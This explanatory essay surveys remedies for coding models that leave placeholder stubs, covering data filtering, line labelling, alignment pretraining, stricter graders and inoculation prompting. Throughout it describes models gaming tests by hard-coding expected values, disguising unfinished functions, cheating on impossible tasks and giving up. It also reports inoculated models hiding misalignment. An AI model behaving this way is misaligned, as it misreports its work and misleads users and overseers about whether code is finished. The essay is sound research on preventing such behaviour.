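A penalty can suppress a habit copied from text. In the invented update-rule example, the model had learned to write TODOs in pretraining, but tests that rejected empty functions nearly eliminated the visible ones. A prompt can also suppress a habit that reward may have taught. Zhong and colleagues' strictest instructions almost stopped GPT-5 from cheating on short impossible problems.

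It is more informative to check whether the fix still works in a different context, such as a messy project or a long job. If a prompt stops the stubs only while it is there, the habit is still in the model. It also matters whether the gaps disappear or only become harder to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer counts the gaps in 100 functions:

| | Marked gaps | Unmarked gaps | Total |
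|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| After a fix that removes gaps | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After a fix that hides gaps | 1 | 9 | 10 |

A search for TODO comments would give both fixes the same excellent result.

Few experiments on remedies count gaps of either kind. Aider counted lazy comments when it changed the edit format, but most of the research on training measures something else:

| Remedy | What researchers measured |
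|---|---|
| Dropping poor files from the training text | Scores on coding problems |
| Labelling good and bad lines | Breaches of Python's style guide, offensive text, personal data |
| Adding role models to the training text | Choices between two actions in a dilemma |
| Using a stricter grader | Answers that list the examples instead of giving a rule |
| Inoculation prompting | Functions that hard-code a test's expected value, and misbehaviour in general |

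Some of the work on inoculation prompting is about hard-coded values, which are a kind of disguised stub, so it is direct evidence about placeholders. The rest is evidence about related behaviour.

### Dropping files full of placeholders

The most direct text remedy is to remove placeholders before the model can learn them. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) did this for an open coding model in *OpenCoder*. One of their more than 130 filtering rules drops a file if over 1% of its lines are placeholders such as "TODO", "FIXME" or an invitation to put code there. In line with the copying view, they explain that such lines are so common in the data that a model becomes more likely to output placeholders instead of code.

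The rule is strictest with short files. A 60-line exercise with one blank to fill in is over the limit, while a 1,000-line file can keep ten TODO comments. That is probably useful, since exercises are where a blank most often takes the place of the whole answer. But the rule also throws away a 60-line program that is complete except for one note about a future improvement, and it keeps any number of functions that contain only `return True`. (A separate rule for Python looks at how often `pass` occurs.)

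The document formula gives a rough estimate of how much such a filter might reduce placeholders. In the invented example, 20 of every 100 tutorials and 2 of every 100 finished files had a placeholder, and a context that fitted both equally well led to a placeholder 11% of the time. If a filter removes 18 of those 20 tutorials, 4 of the remaining 182 documents have a placeholder, and the rate falls to 2.2%.

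It is unknown whether the real rule did anything like this. The OpenCoder team chose its thresholds by inspecting files that only one rule would remove and judging whether they deserved it, but the team doesn't report training a model with and without the TODO rule. It did train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on its whole collection and another on The Stack v2, an existing collection. The new collection gave better results for the same amount of training. However, the collections also differed in their other rules, in how the team removed duplicates and in the web pages it added. The comparison also used scores on coding problems, which can improve without the model leaving fewer TODOs.

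ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) argues against handwritten rules because programmers disagree about what good code is. One of its examples is a class template with many comments, which some people would keep for the explanations and others would drop because it has little code. ByteDance instead had a language model rate 222,066 files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, then trained a smaller model to predict the ratings. It applied the smaller model to all the code it had collected from GitHub and dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 10%.

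The rating prompt doesn't mention TODO comments, but its criteria include "complete and meaningful functionality" and a score of zero for files with little or no effective logic. In principle, this could catch a file of fixed return values that a search for "TODO" would miss. But each file gets a single score, so one stub among forty good functions would barely change it, and the team says the small model still had difficulty identifying files that deserved a zero. Scores on coding problems during pretraining were better with the filter than with minimal rules, but those scores don't measure how many placeholders the model leaves.

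### Popular code and textbook code

Developers could also look for good code instead of removing bad code, but selecting code by popularity made models worse in two tests. SantaCoder, an earlier BigCode model from 2023, did worse when its training code came from repositories with more GitHub stars. The OpenCoder team repeated the test with two models of 1.5 billion parameters. The one trained only on code with at least five stars did worse on coding problems than the one trained on all the code, although it predicted its own training text more accurately. The team's explanation is that starred code is better but less varied.

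*Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open collection of training text, reports a finding that seems to conflict with this. Results on code improved after its team added filtering rules, one of which dropped repositories with few or no stars. But the rules also removed files with too many or too few comments, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with stars.

A repository's star count is a poor indicator of whether its code contains placeholders. All of OBrien and colleagues' TODO comments came from repositories with at least 24 stars, so a filter requiring at least five stars would have kept them all. A popular repository may also be a programming course, full of blanks that the teacher left on purpose.

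Developers can also create training text for the purpose. Microsoft's phi-1 (2023), a small coding model, was trained partly on textbooks and exercises generated by another model. If models copy placeholders from their training text, this approach is promising, because developers can make sure that every exercise includes its solution. However, the model that generates the textbooks may leave placeholders of its own, which the new model would then learn. The OpenCoder team, which took some of its filtering principles from phi-1, also used specially written code in the last phase of pretraining. When the team left out this code and a collection of algorithms, scores on coding problems dropped a lot. This is evidence that well-chosen text helps in general, but it doesn't show whether complete solutions contributed to the higher scores.

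### The cost of deletion

Removing every placeholder from the training data could make a model worse at completing unfinished code. Programmers often ask an assistant to finish the TODOs in a file, and a model that had never seen a TODO comment might treat it as ordinary text or even delete it. It would also be worse at warning users that a file is unfinished.

In a single version of a file, the work described by a TODO comment is usually missing, and Copilot seemed to have learned this pattern. Project histories also show programmers replacing TODOs with working code, so a model that learns from changes can learn that a TODO is something to do. *Seed-Coder* used 74 million commits in this way. The model received a description of each change and some of the project's files as they were before it, and had to predict which files changed and how. The team aimed to match how programmers work,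 and doesn't report whether the model became better at resolving TODOs. Many commits also add TODOs, so a developer who wanted this effect would have to select the commits that replace TODOs with the finished work.

### Labelling lines as good or bad

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, propose keeping the bad text and telling the model that it is bad. They argue that filtering makes models less capable, because good data is scarce, and that a model should learn from undesirable text without imitating it. Their method, called conditional training, has three steps:

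1. A program scores each line or sentence of the training text. It puts a "good" marker in front of those that reach a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the rest.
2. The model trains on the markers and the text together, by ordinary prediction. It learns what tends to follow each marker.
3. When somebody uses the model, the software supplies the "good" marker, and the model continues with the kind of text that followed it in training.

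Applied to the cookie example, the labelled text might look like this:

| Marker | Line |
|---|---|
| good | `def _set_csrf_cookie(request, response):` |
| bad | `# TODO: add cookie logic` |
| bad | `pass` |

In the document formula, the marker is an extra piece of context. It separates finished from unfinished code much more reliably than a file name such as `solutions/solution_1.py`, because the developer put it there for that purpose. It can also label individual lines, whereas a filter has to keep or discard a whole file. If a file contains forty good functions and a stub, the model can learn from the good functions while the label marks the stub as unfinished.

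Korbak and colleagues tested the method on offensive text, personal data and Python code that breaks PEP 8, the language's official style guide. For the code, an existing checker counted breaches such as bad spacing, and the score was the number of breaches per character. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), a later text on the same method, adds that for code the software blocked the "bad" marker, so the model wrote a "good" one before each new line.

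The models were tiny by today's standards, with 124 million parameters. On offensive text, labelling reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, a factor of about 13. It also reduced breaches of Python style, but filtering reduced them further. Korbak and colleagues still prefer labelling overall, because its balance between clean output and general ability was the best or among the best in all three tasks.

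The improvement held up when the researchers searched for prompts that would bring out the bad text, so it wasn't confined to one context. Labelling text from the start of pretraining also worked at least as well as correcting the model after ordinary pretraining, and sometimes far better. If the same is true of placeholders, removing the habit after pretraining will be harder than avoiding teaching it.

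Style is an easy case, however, because a program can check almost every rule. A labelling program that searched for placeholder wording would mark `# TODO` as bad and `return True` as good. Training on those labels would teach the model to write fixed return values, which is the hiding fix from the first table. To avoid this, the labels would have to come from tests or a careful reader, which would take much more work for billions of lines. Some empty bodies are also correct, such as the body of a new Python error type that needs only a name.

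### Better role models

On the persona view, the best remedy is to give the model a better character to play. In the earlier calculation, a single TODO had less effect on a model that already assigned a high probability to the writer being diligent. Developers could try to raise that probability in pretraining by including text about AI systems that behave well.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary text, and one from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These described AI systems in difficult situations, choosing well in one set and badly in the other. The researchers then gave the models thousands of dilemmas with two possible actions. This table shows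 how often each model chose the bad one before any post-training:

| Training text | Dilemmas like those in the documents | Other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The model also improved on dilemmas that the documents didn't cover, so it had learned more than a list of approved answers.

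Much of the difference survived post-training, in which all four models were trained on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about AI behaving well chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about AI behaving badly also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. This result is surprising and needs replicating, but it fits Korbak and colleagues' argument for keeping bad text.

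*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* used a more explicit role model. It inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents. In these comments, the kind of assistant the researchers wanted judged the preceding text by a written set of values. The largest models had three billion parameters. At that size, the model trained with comments throughout pretraining chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than an ordinary model on dilemmas that the training never targeted. The difference was about two points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a fifth of the text.

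The two teams got different results on timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, comments added only near the end brought no improvement on the dilemmas. The methods and tests differ, so each result could be right for its own case. The timing matters to developers because a change to the last tenth takes little compute to try on an existing model.

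The benefit also depended on later training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the gain on dilemmas appeared only when the example answers in post-training were in the same voice as the comments. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the gain, though the model stayed ahead of the others, and mixing in a few of the original safety examples mostly restored it. The team lists reinforcement learning as an open question. Tice and colleagues' post-training didn't include tasks graded by tests either.

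That is a serious gap for anyone hoping to cure placeholders this way, because a coding assistant goes through a great deal of test-graded training, which is the source of the problem on the reward view. Related experiments are not encouraging. Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents about a Claude that never cheats lowered reward hacking only slightly, and Khursheed and colleagues found that models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite having learned a rule against it.

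It is also unclear whether better values would change how a model writes code. A model that picks the honest action in a story about a drug trial may never connect it with leaving a function empty. The comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* are written for web text, and the team sees no need to add them to code. A version aimed at placeholder work would need documents about assistants who finish long, dull jobs or say exactly where they stopped. Researchers would then need to count the gaps the trained model leaves in its work.

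### Repairing the grader

A remedy aimed at text can make a shortcut rarer before reinforcement learning begins, but if the grader still rewards the shortcut, training will keep reinforcing it. Under the update rule, making a stub rarer only delayed the point at which it became dominant. Changing the reward can prevent this, as Helff and colleagues' strict grader did for their train puzzles.

The table uses invented numbers to show how different remedies would affect three kinds of answer. In this example, an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 40% of the time and scores 1 when it does.

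| Grader | Honest attempt | Visible TODO | Disguised stub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tests | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Weak tests, minus 0.50 for the word "TODO" | 0.40 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| Strong tests | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Strong tests, plus 0.20 for an admitted gap | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Penalising the word "TODO" leaves a disguised stub as the highest-scoring answer and removes the one kind of gap that users can easily find. Stronger tests make the stub itself fail. Before training starts, a developer can check whether the tests are strong enough by replacing a known correct solution with `return True`. If the tests still pass, training on the task will teach the model to write stubs.

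Completeness checks, such as Aider's size check or a reviewing model with a list of the requested parts, can help where tests are hard to write. But a size check rewards padding, and a reviewing model may accept a heading and a confident paragraph as a finished section. It is safer to use such checks in addition to tests, and to keep a few that never affect the reward. If scores rise on the rewarded checks but not on the others, the model is probably learning to pass the checks without completing the work.

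In the last row, the model gets credit for openly saying what is unfinished. This credit has to be larger than the disguised stub's chance of passing, or hiding the gap still gets more reward on average. With the weak tests above, no reasonable credit would be enough, so credit for honesty can supplement strong tests but can't replace them.

It can also encourage giving up. If an honest attempt has only a 10% chance of success, it earns 0.10 on average and an admitted gap earns 0.20. A model would learn to stop trying at such tasks, and would then never get better at them. The problem goes away if the model can try first, run its own checks, and admit the gap only if the attempt has failed:

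```
expected reward = q + (1 − q) × c
```

Here q is the chance of success and c is the credit for an admitted gap. With q = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the formula gives 0.28, which is better than giving up at once or hiding the failure. The formula assumes that the model can tell when it has failed and that the grader checks the admission. Without that check, a model could earn the credit with a TODO about a minor detail above a function that does nothing.

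Giving models an acceptable way to stop also seems to help some of them after training is finished. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could end the run by flagging a faulty task.

A repaired grader affects only the behaviour it can detect, on the kinds of task it grades. A model that has learned those tasks well may still copy stubs from a user's project.

### Asking for the fault during training

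When a developer can't repair the grader or replace the example answers, they can use inoculation prompting, which changes the request instead. Two teams developed it at the same time. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied it to hard-coded answers, and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) applied it mainly to the spread of bad behaviour from one task to others.

The developer takes example answers that contain a fault, adds an instruction asking for that fault to each request, and trains the model on these pairs. When people use the model, the instruction is absent, and the developer hopes the fault will be too. In the cookie example, the training request would say to leave the function empty, so an answer containing `pass` would be following instructions, whereas under the original request it was careless.

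This resembles the difference between an unrequested stub and a skeleton the user asked for. In the persona calculation, the requested skeleton carried almost no information about the writer. Tan and colleagues suggest, more generally, that the instruction makes the faulty answer less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model as a whole. The usual training loss for an answer is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to it. If an instruction raises p from 1% to 80%, the loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.2, and the model has little left to learn from that answer.

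Wichers and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to placeholder work. They trained Qwen 2 7B, a base model, on short Python problems whose answers hard-coded the value expected by the one test in the request. They counted a new program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed two hidden tests, which checked whether the solution was general.

Training on these answers with ordinary requests taught the model to hack. When the training requests instead asked for code that worked only for the given test, the trained model hacked less and solved more problems. All four versions of the instruction that the team tried had this effect. With two of them, the model solved more problems than before training, even though every answer it had learned from was a hack. The researchers think it still learned Python syntax and how to follow a request. Unrelated instructions, such as to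 avoid C#, worked much less well, so changing the prompt between training and use doesn't by itself explain the result. Inoculation also worked better than training as usual and asking for a general solution afterwards.

The instructions that worked best as inoculations were usually those that made the untrained model commit the fault. In four of the five cases tested, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it inoculated ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, which supports Tan and colleagues' explanation. The exception was Qwen 2 on the hard-coding task, where none of the instructions made the untrained model hack, yet they still protected it. Perhaps they raised the probability of a hack by too little to show up in the count, or perhaps surprise is only part of the explanation.

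Inoculation can depend heavily on the exact wording of the instruction. In another of the team's tests, on agreeing with users' wrong answers, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the fault more common when a user asked for it. A developer also has to know about a fault before writing the instruction, which is easier for TODO comments than for a shortcut nobody has noticed.

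Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on insecure code and two other kinds of data that normally cause emergent misalignment. They put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example. When later prompted without that sentence, the models showed almost no general misalignment, but they kept the narrow habits they had learned. The model trained on insecure code, for example, still wrote insecure code.

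The two results fit together if an inoculation protects only against what it describes. Wichers and colleagues' instruction described hard-coding, which became rarer. Tan and colleagues' instruction described an evil character, and the model didn't take on that character but still wrote insecure code. If that is right, training on stubs with the words "You are a lazy programmer" might stop carelessness from spreading to other work without stopping the stubs themselves. An instruction to leave functions empty would be the better choice for reducing stubs. Tan and colleagues' result is also more evidence that a model can learn a coding habit without the matching general character, which makes it harder to hold that stubs are simply the work of a careless persona.

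Inoculation can also hide misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that some prompts, such as "You write insecure code", still brought out general misalignment, although they didn't ask for it and weren't used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with eight training runs of GPT-4.1 and reported misalignment even under some harmless prompts. A developer who tested only without a prompt would have missed it. This matters for coding agents, which nearly always run with long instructions from their makers.

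The outcome also depends on the details of training. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes a version that picks each instruction at random from a small set and trains the model to predict both the instruction and the answer. Training on the whole conversation suppressed accompanying traits more strongly than training on the answer alone. OpenAI's service trains on the answer alone, as did Tan and colleagues.

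All of these models learned from fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, and Wichers and colleagues left that case for later work. They suggest letting the model answer the ordinary request, then inserting the instruction before the training step. The model would try to do the job properly, and it would associate whatever it learned from a rewarded stub with requests for stubs. Honest answers would get the same misleading instruction, since nobody has separated them from the stubs. That may be tolerable, because when they used their instructions on training data without the fault, the models did the main task about as well as before, though one that learned from online arguments became worse at following instructions.
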